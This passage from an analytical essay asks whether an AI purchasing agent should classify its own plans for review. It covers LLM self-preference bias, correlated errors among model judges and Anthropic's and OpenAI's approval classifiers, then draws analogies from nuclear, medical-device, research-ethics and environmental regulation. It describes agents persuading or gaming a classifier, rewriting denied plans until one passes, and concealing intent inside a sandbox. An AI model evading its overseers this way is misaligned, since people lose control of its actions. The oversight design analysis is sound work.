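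The bias was also hard to detect with ordinary tests. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches that GPT-5 had written, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats where the bias had appeared. A clinic could therefore test its agent on sample orders written by staff, find that it classifies them very well, and then let it classify its own orders without having detected the bias.

The AUROC figures come from one coding test with two models, and the bias was weaker and less consistent when models answered questions. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, and apparently nobody has repeated it on later ones. Two related findings support the study's result. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 corrected errors in its own output 41.4% less often than the same errors from outside. The average shortfall across fourteen open models was 64.5%, but adding the single word "Wait"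 reduced it by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). The models could evidently have corrected many of the errors they left in their own work.

### Telling a model that the work is its own

In Khullar and colleagues' study, a model's average ratings stayed within about half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed a patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The bias appeared when the model had actually produced the patch earlier in the conversation.

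*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model scored sets of ingredients for a story, labelled either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "your own selection" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, and whether the label was true made no measurable difference. In a second test, on research proposals, the same label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points out of ten and slightly lowered feasibility scores.

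The difference may come from the task. Tests show whether a patch passes, but whether a set of story ingredients is original is a matter of judgment, so a label can more easily affect the answer. Deciding whether an order is "routine" seems closer to judging originality. The clinic would lose nothing by leaving the proposer's identity out of the classifier's instructions.

### What a second copy removes

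The cheapest way to separate the roles is to start a new conversation with the same model and ask it to judge the plan.

| Source of error | Does a second copy remove it? |
| --- | --- |
| Interest | Largely, if its only task is to judge |
| Commitment | Probably most of it |
| Shared blind spots | No |
| Strategic misdescription | No, if it relies on the proposer's account |

The evidence on commitment isn't unanimous. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then asked the same model to find them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. However, Song couldn't check the records of these same-model reviews against the model's raw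 output, and the reviewer saw the original request in only one of the two kinds of session.

A copy may also favour work that resembles its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers in medical conversations and, on average, placed their own answers too high at every conversation length. Chae and colleagues found no such preference in unlabelled work after controlling for quality, but their story ingredients came from a fixed list, so there was no writing style to recognize.

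Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. Suppose two classifiers each miss 20% of false admissions. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 4%. If their blind spots are identical, the second catches nothing the first missed, and together they still miss 20%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a code generator and a reviewer from the same model family are closer to the second case, because they share training data and methods.

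Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models.

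Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ the average correlation. A clinic that put every order to ten models and counted votes would be paying for ten opinions and getting about three and a half.

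Using a different model as a reviewer still seems to help, but the gain in Song's experiment may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair.

Separate reviewers can also be poor at the job. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten current models judge finished code without knowing its author, and they were right only 53% of the time. Some models accepted most of the faulty code, and others rejected about half of the correct code. These results don't necessarily contradict an AUROC of 0.99, because Cuadron and Gupta's examples were probably much harder. Their faulty code came from agents that had tested their work, believed it was finished and submitted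 it, so the easy mistakes were already gone. A classifier that checks plans after a competent proposer has checked them will also be left with the harder mistakes.

### Keeping the proposer's explanations from the classifier

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a separate model make the decision, but Anthropic shows that model only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's messages or command results.

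According to OpenAI, the main benefit of separation is that the reviewer has a narrower job than the agent and no task to finish. Trębacz and colleagues add that a separate call to a model makes the approval policy easier to test and improve. But the reviewer is also a Codex agent, so it probably shares some of the main agent's blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

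Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. An agent might claim, for example, that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. An honest agent can also mislead the classifier. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a second agent that reads the first one's reasoning can inherit its misunderstanding. If the purchasing agent sincerely believes that "reorder" covers substitutes, a fluent explanation may convince the classifier too.

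When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier did worse on real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Anthropic doesn't report how much worse, and because it added the messages and results together, the test doesn't show how much harm the messages did by themselves. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for because it didn't receive their requests.

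The drawback is that the classifier lacks facts the agent has found, which probably contributed to its errors on AmPermBench. It can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. In the clinic, the agent's note that every listed vendor had run out of nitrile gloves is relevant and may well be true, but the classifier would see the order for latex gloves without it.

An agent's explanations can also reach the classifier through delegation. When an agent delegates work to a helper, the helper receives the agent's instructions where a user's request would normally be, so everything looks authorized to a classifier watching the helper. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when the agent delegates it, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the user said.

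The proposer can still shape the plan itself when its words are withheld from the classifier. Claude Code's classifier treats a string of joined commands as one action. If the agent writes a harmful program to a file and then runs it, the classifier judges the contents of the file. These rules address the programming equivalent of plan B, in which each step looks harmless alone. They work only where the classifier can recognize the steps as parts of one plan.

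### The case for letting the proposer classify

Self-classification has several advantages. It takes little extra work, because the proposer has already read everything relevant and a developer can ask it a follow-up question. Khullar and colleagues note that this also lets the developer reuse computation from the main conversation. The proposer often has facts that a separate classifier lacks, such as where a job number came from. If the proposer records its reasons, someone can check them later. Regulators accept versions of this arrangement in fields as sensitive as nuclear power.

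For formal criteria, the conflict of interest does little harm because anyone can recheck an order's total. But a program can calculate it at least as easily as the agent can, so the agent isn't needed. The agent's knowledge is most valuable for semantic criteria, where its bias is also hardest to detect.

The clinic can use information from the agent without accepting its classification of the order. The agent could report facts that the classifier can verify, such as the stock status on the vendor's page, instead of arguing that the order is routine. This would restore some of the information that Anthropic's design gives up, though a web page can contain planted instructions.

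### Random audits

If the agent does classify its own plans, the manager can review a random sample of those it admits. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 admitted orders are false admissions, as in the earlier example, and the manager audits 5% of admitted orders at $60 per audit. Out of 10,000 admitted orders, 20 are mistakes, and the manager spends $30,000 on 500 audits to find an average of one. Random audits are therefore a poor way to catch rare mistakes, but they are useful for detecting an agent that makes many.

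Audits discourage human clerks from doing careless work, but they don't have this effect on an AI agent that doesn't learn from one task to the next. An audit changes such an agent's behaviour only if somebody uses the result to change its instructions, permissions or training.

Catching a mistaken plan early also matters, because later plans can depend on it. In Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment, coding agents worked through 20 successive requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. A request that started from code with an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as one that started from sound code. When someone outside told the agent "verification failed" straight after a mistake and gave it one chance to repair the code, the share of sequences that ended in working code rose from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than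 on code that had been right all along.

The clinic's purchases can build on one another in the same way. Its formal test relies on the past six months of orders, so one wrongly admitted order of latex gloves would let latex pass for the next six months. An audit in the first week would prevent this, so the manager should look first at products the clinic has never bought.

### Letting the proposer refer but not exempt

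The clinic could instead use an asymmetric rule, under which the agent may send its own plan to the manager but may not excuse it from review. Let $C$ be the set of plans that the classifier admits and $F$ the set that the proposer refers. The plans that go ahead are

$$C \setminus F \subseteq C$$

For any given set of plans, the proposer can only reject plans that the classifier would admit, so it can cause false rejections but not false admissions. Progent applies the same principle to permissions. The rule also fits the proposer's incentives. An agent trying to finish its task has little reason to ask for a delay, so its doubts about a plan deserve attention even though its assurances don't.

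Suppose the classifier admits 10,000 orders, 20 of them by mistake, and the agent refers 5 of those 20 for review, along with 100 correctly admitted orders. The 105 reviews cost $6,300. If each mistake would have cost $5,000, the clinic avoids $25,000 in losses.

Some evidence suggests that systems can tolerate unnecessary referrals. Cuadron and Gupta deliberately told two models that correct work had failed. Doing this for one correct submission in ten reduced the share of completed sequences by at most 2 percentage points, but doing it for every second one cancelled most of the benefit of feedback. But a false alarm in that experiment made the model try again, whereas in the clinic it takes up the manager's time.

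An agent subject to commitment bias may not refer the plans that most need review. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models predict less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic AI agent, and that their predictions about the generic agent were at least as accurate. So it might help for the clinic to ask its agent whether a manager should look at an order like this one if another agent had proposed it. Nobody seems to have tested this on membership checks.

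The asymmetric rule also assumes that the plan stays the same. If the classifier rejects a plan, the agent may rewrite it until the classifier wrongly accepts it. To limit this, Codex stops after repeated denials, and Claude Code hands the session back to a person after three denials in a row or twenty in total. OpenAI also monitors for attempts to game the reviewer.

### An independent classifier needs its own information

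Unlike a random audit, a separate classifier can stop a bad plan before it takes effect. But the classifier also needs a source of facts other than the proposer. Park and Choi had a strong model judge an agent's changes, giving it the agent's complete work, its latest changes and a history of previous verdicts. Of the changes the model accepted, 44% made the product worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the same model accepted no failures.

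The information a classifier needs therefore depends on the criterion. The order form is enough to check an amount, but the classifier needs the clinic's allergy policy to judge whether a substitute is suitable, and the recall register to catch plan D. A cheap model with access to that register would catch the recalled gloves more reliably than a much better one that reads only the agent's order.

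A clinic that can't afford a second model can still use the asymmetric rule. Software would apply the formal tests, and the agent could refer any order that passed them but seemed unusual. Some bad orders would get through, but the agent could no longer approve one by calling it routine.

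## Self-classification in nuclear power, medical AI and research ethics

American nuclear operators decide about 49,000 times a year whether a change to a reactor needs the regulator's approval. Makers of medical AI devices and sellers of AI systems in the European Union make similar decisions about their own products, and the US government once proposed letting university researchers do the same for their own studies. They all have the same conflict of interest as the clinic's purchasing agent, because a review would delay them. But regulators have given them written criteria, require them to keep records, and can inspect the results.

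### Eight criteria for changing a reactor

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor, it relies on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents that engineers have analysed for it. Under a rule known as 10 CFR 50.59, the operator may change what the report describes without a licence amendment, the NRC's formal approval of a change to the licence. There are two conditions. The change must not affect the licence's technical specifications, which include the plant's operating limits, and it must not meet any of eight criteria. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the online text of the rule, an operator needs an amendment if the change would:

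1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result;
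7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material; or
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report used to establish the design or its safety.

Most of these criteria are semantic, and the rule sets no numerical threshold for "more than minimal". The fifth and sixth are the hardest to apply, because the operator has to judge whether the change could cause something that nobody has analysed.

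Operators first screen each change to see whether it needs a full evaluation against the eight criteria. *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, reports about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor each year. Each evaluation must include written reasons, and the operator must send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. However, NRC staff told the Inspector General that the rule doesn't require records of the screening, so it requires written reasons for only about one in a hundred screened changes. Industry guidance calls for operators to keep some screening records under their own procedures.

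### San Onofre's new steam generators

San Onofre, a nuclear plant on the coast of southern California, had two working reactors with two steam generators each. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water. The generators were wearing out, so in 2004 the operator, Southern California Edison, ordered four new ones from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Edison expected the project to cost about $680 million.

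Each new generator was heavier than the old one and had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. In its screening, Edison listed the differences and identified three changes that needed an evaluation, all in methods of calculation. One was a switch from one stress-analysis program, ANSYS, to another, ABAQUS. Edison then answered "N/A" to the first seven criteria, which apply to physical changes, and "no" to the eighth. It concluded that installing the generators did not require a licence amendment, although some related changes to the technical specifications did.

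The most important judgment therefore came during screening. Edison decided then that none of the physical differences needed an evaluation, so it never had to apply the seven criteria meant for them.

In 2009, three NRC inspectors reviewed 35 items, including the paperwork for the first reactor's generators, and found nothing wrong with that paperwork. The inspector who handled it was on roughly his second inspection of this kind and recalled spending two or three days on the paperwork.

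On January 31, 2012, after 11 months of operation, a tube in one of the second reactor's generators leaked, and the operators shut the reactor down. Edison estimated the dose to a member of the public at 0.00005 millirem, compared with an annual limit of 100. But more than 100 tubes had worn against one another, and eight later failed pressure tests. The other reactor, already shut down for refuelling, also had unexpected wear. In June 2013, Edison announced that it would close both permanently.

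### What the Inspector General found

The Inspector General's inquiry of October 2014 found at least 14 changes in methods of evaluation that Edison's screening had not listed. NRC experts also criticised unsupported general claims in the paperwork, such as that the new materials were a "vast improvement". The inquiry concluded that there was "no assurance" that the 2009 inspectors had been right to accept Edison's decision.

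NRC officials still disagreed about whether Edison had needed an amendment. A former deputy head of the regional office thought Edison should have asked for one. The acting head of reactor regulation said gaps in the records made it impossible to tell. Three senior NRC officials, Dapas, Dean and Tracy, reported in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (2015) that the inspectors who investigated the leak had found Edison's decision consistent with the rule.

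Part of the disagreement was about the rule's wording. An operator may switch to a new method without an amendment if the NRC has approved that method for the "intended application". Edison didn't say in its evaluation whether the NRC had approved ABAQUS. Inspectors later decided that the switch wouldn't have required an amendment, because the NRC had approved the program for "similar applications" at other plants. The NRC Office of the Inspector General objected that the rule doesn't use the word "similar". The clinic has the same difficulty deciding whether a similar glove counts as a reorder.

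The NRC's inspections also concentrated on the evaluations. In 2009, the team looked at eight evaluations and 15 changes that Edison had screened out. If San Onofre's two reactors produced changes at the national rate, Edison had completed about 30 evaluations and screened out about 2,800 changes since the previous inspection three years earlier. The inspectors would have seen about a quarter of the evaluations but only one in 190 of the screened-out changes. They chose items for their likely importance to safety, so the sample was better than these fractions suggest, but inspectors were still unlikely to find an operator's screening mistakes.

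The operators' summaries didn't help much either. The Inspector General checked how NRC project managers had handled 21 recent updates to safety reports. The managers had reviewed only five within the 90-day limit, and only two of their reviews mentioned the changes operators had made under 50.59. Of two managers interviewed, one thought another group reviewed those changes, and the other thought regional inspectors used the information.

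### Would a full review have found the fault?

The tubes wore out because of a design error. The designers had underestimated how severe conditions inside the generators would be, and the flow of water and steam made the tubes vibrate and rub together. Dapas and colleagues argue that 50.59 had no bearing on this. Operators are supposed to establish that a change is safe before they apply the rule, which determines only whether the NRC must approve the change. Nobody had recognised the error, so Edison didn't consider it in its evaluation.

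The former head of the NRC's reactor regulation office made a similar argument to the Inspector General. He said that the 50.59 process would not have prevented the leak and isn't meant to stop an operator from buying bad equipment. He added that since 1989, 53 plants had replaced their steam generators under 50.59, compared with six that first obtained a license amendment, and that he knew of no similar trouble at the other plants.

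A former head of the regional office disagreed. He conceded that an amendment review wouldn't have validated the design, but he thought reviewers would have asked about the void fraction, the share of the flow's volume that is steam. San Onofre's design allowed up to 95%, while no other plant exceeded 90%. This is the best evidence that a review could have helped, because reviewers could have compared that figure with other plants'. But he was speaking after the failure, and Edison might have satisfied the reviewers with the same faulty calculations.

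Dapas and colleagues also had some stake in the answer. Dapas ran the regional office that had carried out the 2009 inspection, though he was not in charge at the time, and Dean ran the office responsible for reviewing amendments. Even so, their central point is sound. If the engineers' model understates how violently the tubes will vibrate, anyone who relies on it will conclude that a malfunction is no more likely than before, so the operator can apply all eight criteria honestly and still get the wrong answer.

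A review can be worthwhile even if it would probably miss the fault. Suppose that San Onofre was the only serious failure among the 53 replacements, that it wasted the full $680 million, and that an amendment review had a 30% chance of preventing it. Reviewing every replacement would then have saved an average of $680 million × 0.3 ÷ 53, or about $3.8 million per replacement, and would have been worthwhile if each review cost less than that, including delays. One failure is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and the $680 million is probably too low because Edison also lost two reactors.

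The NRC kept the rule and promised better training and clearer guidance. The eight criteria were unchanged in July 2026. The NRC is revising its regulations under a presidential order that calls for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" in safety assessments where feasible. The revision could eventually affect terms like "more than minimal".

### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

A maker of an AI medical device may want to retrain its software every few months as it collects more data. Each change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness would normally need a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA instead approves a set of future changes when it reviews the device.

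According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, a plan should have three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them; and
- an assessment of their impact.

The guidance has had its present scope since December 2024. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the final version covers AI in general, whereas the draft covered only machine learning.

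Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software on new scans from the hospital scanners it already supports. The plan would specify a test set and require the new version to detect at least 92% of strokes without raising more false alarms. If the retrained version detects 93% and passes the other tests, the company can release it without a new application, but the plan wouldn't cover a version that detects 91%.

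The company does this membership check itself. Much of it is easy because the FDA approved the test and the pass mark in advance, which makes them a rule in Kaplow's sense. But if a hospital buys a newer version of a supported scanner, the company still has to judge whether its scans are the kind of data the plan describes. A test set can also become out of date as the patient population changes, so the software can pass the test while performing worse in use.

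The FDA guidance also covers labelling and duties under the manufacturer's quality system, and includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The quality system, which is the manufacturer's set of controls on design and production, must contain records of changes and their testing that FDA inspectors can examine.

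For many devices, when a change falls outside the plan, the manufacturer first decides under the ordinary rules whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the answer is no, the manufacturer records its reasons and proceeds without submitting the change to the FDA. A company that wrongly treats a change as covered by its plan, or as too small to matter, may sell a device without the clearance it needs. The FDA can then treat the device as adulterated or misbranded and take the company to court.

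The plan replaces a vague test with a precise one for changes that somebody foresaw, but the vague test still applies to the rest. Similarly, the clinic's manager could approve a particular substitute glove in advance, by brand and material, and keep "routine" as the test for everything else.

### Letting researchers exempt themselves

Federally funded research on people in the United States usually falls under a regulation called the Common Rule. Many studies need approval from an institutional review board, or IRB, the committee that protects research participants. Some low-risk studies, such as many surveys, are exempt from most of the rule's requirements. At many universities, IRB staff decide whether a study is exempt.

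In 2015, the government proposed an online tool that would make this decision from a researcher's answers. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and research institutions, had started testing one the year before. Ten universities put 542 studies through the partnership's questionnaire, called a wizard, and their IRBs judged the same studies independently.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* reports that researchers took less than 15 minutes on average with the wizard. It fully processed only 264 studies, just under half. It flagged roughly 30% of the studies for possible concerns, such as participants who were children or prisoners, or researchers who taught the students they were studying. It flagged another 120 because the answers suggested that the researcher had misunderstood what counts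 as "research" or "human subjects".

For the 264 studies that the wizard fully processed, its classification matched the IRB's 81% of the time, leaving about 50 mismatches. In at least 10 of these, the university applied stricter standards than the federal rules required, and in up to 23 others, the researcher had misunderstood the exempt categories. The association suggests that without these cases, the match rate might have been as high as 94%.

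The first adjustment is reasonable, but the second is much less so. A researcher who misunderstands the categories would also get the wrong answer from a real tool, and nobody would be there to correct it. Counting only the 10 cases of stricter standards as agreement gives an agreement rate of about 85%. The association also doesn't report how many disagreements were false admissions, in which the wizard exempted a study that the IRB would have reviewed.

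At least one type of false admission was a known risk, because the wizard did not adequately screen for studies that collected sensitive information, such as reports of crimes or drug use, along with details that could identify participants. The partnership later added questions to catch these studies and sent them to the IRB. It also moved the disqualifying questions to the beginning, so a researcher with an ineligible study could find out in under four minutes.

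The pilot couldn't test whether researchers would give misleading answers to avoid a review, because doing so gained them nothing. According to Temple University's *IRB Wizard*, a set of instructions for participants, the wizard gave only an "unofficial determination", which researchers copied into their usual application to the IRB.

### Why the 2017 rule left the tool out

The final rule appeared in January 2017, before the partnership had published its results. According to *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (Federal Register, 2017), many commenters on the proposal thought it gave researchers too much leeway to decide whether their own work was exempt. Several also complained that they couldn't comment properly on a tool that didn't exist yet. The government dropped or revised proposals that relied on standards it had not yet published, and it left out the requirement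 to determine exemptions in specified ways. The Association for Psychological Science likewise attributes that omission partly to the lack of a widely used tool.

Some people also thought that the tool would deprive researchers of useful advice, since an IRB can't advise on a study it never hears about. *Changes to Common Rule Would Change Exemptions* quotes an official named Stockdale, who described talking to researchers with exempt studies about consent and what would be reasonable for their projects.

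The final rule left open who may decide that a study is exempt, according to CITI Program's *Final Rule Material Changes to Exempt Determination Process* (2018), and didn't prohibit investigators from deciding for themselves. Universities have since adopted different policies. Georgetown University's *Exempt Research* allows only IRB staff to decide, and cites the federal research-protection office's advice against letting investigators decide independently because of the potential conflict of interest. Purdue University's *Exemption Determinations* also bars investigators from deciding entirely on their own, but allows the IRB to design procedures through which they can make the decision.

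### High-risk AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that it generally treats as high-risk, including hiring, education and credit scoring. Under Article 6(3), a system for one of these uses is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepares for an assessment. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

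The provider, usually the company that develops the system, decides whether the exemption applies. For example, a provider could plausibly exempt a program that sorts job applications by the position named on the form, but not one that ranks applicants by their personal histories. Under Article 6(4) of the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider must document its assessment before selling the system, register the system, and show the assessment to national authorities on request. Authorities can fine a provider if they find that it misclassified a system to avoid the requirements.

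The 2026 amendments delayed the start of the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to the listed uses, so it is too soon to know how often providers will exempt their own systems or how often authorities will disagree.

### Criteria, records, audits and penalties

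| Scheme | Criteria | Record of the decision | Audit | Penalty for a wrong classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 CFR 50.59 | Eight general criteria, mostly about risk | Written reasons for evaluations, but not for changes that the operator screens out | NRC inspectors take a sample every three years | Depends on the effect on safety |
| FDA change control plans | Modifications and tests approved for one device | Test results and change records | FDA inspectors can examine the records | Court action over an adulterated or misbranded device |
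| Research exemption wizard | Federal categories, turned into a questionnaire | The researcher's answers and the result | IRBs could monitor studies through the wizard | Federal agencies can withdraw funding for serious breaches of the Common Rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3)–(4) | Four conditions, plus no significant risk and no profiling | Written assessment and registration | Authorities can request the assessment | Fines for misclassifying a system to avoid the requirements |

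The FDA's scheme is the narrowest and leaves the least to the applicant's judgment, because the regulator has approved a test for a particular product. The NRC's criteria apply to almost any change in a reactor, including unforeseen ones, but two experts can apply them to the same paperwork and disagree.

San Onofre suggests that a record should begin with the first decision that can end the process. In the clinic, the agent makes that decision when it labels an order "routine". If it gives reasons only for orders it considers unusual, the manager will have a careful explanation for the purple gloves but none for the latex ones. One sentence per order would be enough, such as "latex gloves, never bought before, replacing nitrile". The manager could then audit orders the agent had called routine. The manager would need to set aside time for this, since the NRC's managers received the operators'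 summaries and mostly didn't use them.

Penalties mainly discourage applicants from misclassifying a change deliberately or carelessly. They do much less to prevent mistakes that the applicant can't see. The NRC treated the errors in Edison's 50.59 evaluation as a minor violation. It gave more weight to Edison's failure to verify the design, which it rated as of low-to-moderate safety significance. Losing the plant cost Edison more than either finding, and Edison had a strong reason to avoid that loss. It needed someone to check the design calculations without relying on the designers' model.

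## Conditions that revoke a pre-approval

A membership check happens at one moment, but the facts behind it can change before the plan is complete. The clinic's agent might correctly classify a glove order as pre-approved at 10 a.m., and the manufacturer might recall the gloves at noon, while the boxes are still in the vendor's warehouse. The kind of limit the manager wrote into the template determines whether the gloves still arrive.

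### Four kinds of limit

| Kind of limit | When it takes effect | Example for the clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusion | When the classifier checks a plan | "No product under recall" |
| Expiry date or budget | When a date arrives or the money runs out | The template ends after 90 days or $20,000 of orders |
| Tripwire | When a stated event occurs, even if a plan is already under way | A recall notice cancels the approval for that product |
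| Withdrawal | When the approver decides, for any reason | The manager tells the agent to stop buying gloves |

An exclusion would stop plan D, the order placed the day after a recall notice, if the classifier looked up the notice. It wouldn't stop the 10 a.m. order, which passed the check two hours before the recall, but a tripwire could still cancel that order before it shipped.

A 90-day expiry date works even if nobody notices a change, but it ends the approval on day 90 whether the recall happened on day 2 or not at all. The manager can withdraw the approval in response to any problem, but this works only if the manager hears about the problem and the withdrawal reaches the agent in time. A human clerk's authority can also lapse under agency law even if nobody wrote a limit, but software stops only if somebody has built in a way to stop it.

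### A tripwire for plan D

A complete revocation condition specifies what to observe, how much of it triggers revocation, who watches for it, whether the approval can be restored, and what the executor should do in the meantime. An instruction such as "Stop if there is a safety problem" omits most of these details.

| Part | Tripwire for the clinic's gloves |
| --- | --- |
| Observable | A recall notice from the FDA's public listings, the manufacturer or the vendor |
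| Threshold | One notice that names the manufacturer and product, whatever the lot number |
| Watcher | A program searches the listings every morning and again before each order; the head nurse enters any notices that come by post |
| Reset | Only the manager can restore the approval, and must record the reason |
| Safe state | The agent stops buying the product, cancels orders that haven't shipped, and tells the manager how many days of gloves are left; staff set aside the boxes in the storeroom |

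The threshold ignores lot numbers because the order form doesn't include them, so there will be some false alarms when a recall covers only lots the clinic never received. The manager should also make a failed search block glove orders until someone fixes the search program. If a failed search counts as "no recall found", the tripwire can stop working without anyone knowing.

How a suspended approval is restored should depend on why it was suspended. An approval suspended because of a high price could return automatically when the price falls, but one suspended because gloves were recalled shouldn't return just because 30 days have passed, since the gloves would still be unsafe. Stopping all purchases during a suspension would be simpler to program, but it could leave a clinic without the gauze or syringes it needs to treat patients safely.

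### Extraordinary circumstances in environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act usually requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before proceeding. A categorical exclusion exempts a category of actions from detailed study if the category normally has no significant effect. More than 80 agencies have over 2,000 exclusions in total. In *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions*, Scarlett (2026) interprets "normally" as "considerably more often than not". Scarlett chairs the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises agencies on the act.

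A class defined by what normally happens will include some exceptions, so agencies also look for extraordinary circumstances, which are facts suggesting that a usually harmless action could do significant damage this time. Typical examples involve endangered species or historic sites.

Suppose an exclusion covers trails less than a mile long, and an agency wants to build a half-mile trail through the nesting ground of an endangered bird. The Congressional Research Service describes extraordinary circumstances as conditions that preclude the use of an exclusion, which would mean the agency has to study the trail. Under Scarlett's more permissive guidance, the bird's presence alone doesn't rule out the exclusion, unless the agency's own procedures provide otherwise. The agency may still use the exclusion if it finds that significant harm is unlikely, or if it changes the project to avoid the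 harm, for instance by building after the nesting season. It should then briefly document its reasons.

Agencies' own procedures now matter more, because the council's government-wide regulations ended in April 2025 and its new guidance isn't binding. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* leave most of the department's procedures to a separate handbook. The Department of Energy (2025) kept its exclusions in its regulations but moved the procedures elsewhere. It also reclassified one group of routine and administrative actions, which no longer need review under the act. The Department of Agriculture still makes a "Finding of Applicability and No Extraordinary Circumstance", a term listed in its rule in the Federal Register (2026). The name reflects two separate questions, whether the project fits the category and whether anything unusual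 disqualifies it.

The environmental law group Earthjustice objected that the Department of Agriculture's 2025 rule unlawfully expanded the department's discretion over extraordinary circumstances. The worry is reasonable, since an agency that wants to build a trail has an interest in finding that birds near the route don't require a study. But a strict rule would require one even if the birds had left for the winter.

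Agencies check for extraordinary circumstances before they act, so these circumstances are exclusions rather than tripwires in the clinic's terms. If the birds arrive after construction begins, this check won't stop the work, but other laws might.

Withdrawing a pre-approval may not revoke copies of it. Under Scarlett's guidance, an agency may adopt another agency's exclusion and keep using it after the original agency removes it, as long as the rationale remains valid. Similarly, if a second clinic copied the glove template, the first manager's withdrawal wouldn't affect the copy.

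### The go-arounds that pilots don't make

Airline pilots have long had precise conditions for abandoning a landing and a well-practised, safe way to do it. A landing approach is stable if the aircraft is on the correct path, has its wheels and flaps set, is flying close to its target speed, and is descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute. Under guidance from the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, an aircraft had to be stable by 1,000 feet above the ground when flying on instruments, or by 500 feet in clear weather. Otherwise the crew was supposed to go around, which means climbing away to try the landing again.

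Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, report that crews continued 95% to 97% of unstable approaches instead of going around. The foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) gives round figures of 4% of approaches unstable and 3% of those ending in a go-around. These figures are about a decade old. A couple of airlines told the project that their crews complied with go-around policy nearly every time, so low compliance isn't inevitable.

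The project surveyed 2,340 pilots about an unstable approach they had flown. It randomly assigned pilots who had experienced both outcomes to describe either a go-around or a landing. Those who described a landing rated the riskiness of the instability at 2.36 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.20 for those who described a go-around. Hindsight may account for some of the difference, because the first group knew they had landed. Across the whole survey, 56% of the pilots who described a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to make it, but only 13% of those who described a landing remembered such a prompt. People also tend to continue a plan once they have started it.

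Managers paid little attention to the problem. Of the 128 managers in a separate survey, only 34 would estimate the industry's compliance rate, and their average guess was 20%. Most policies required a go-around if an approach broke one limit, but many airlines' monitoring programs reported an approach only if it broke more than one. A pilot could reasonably conclude that the company didn't care about single violations.

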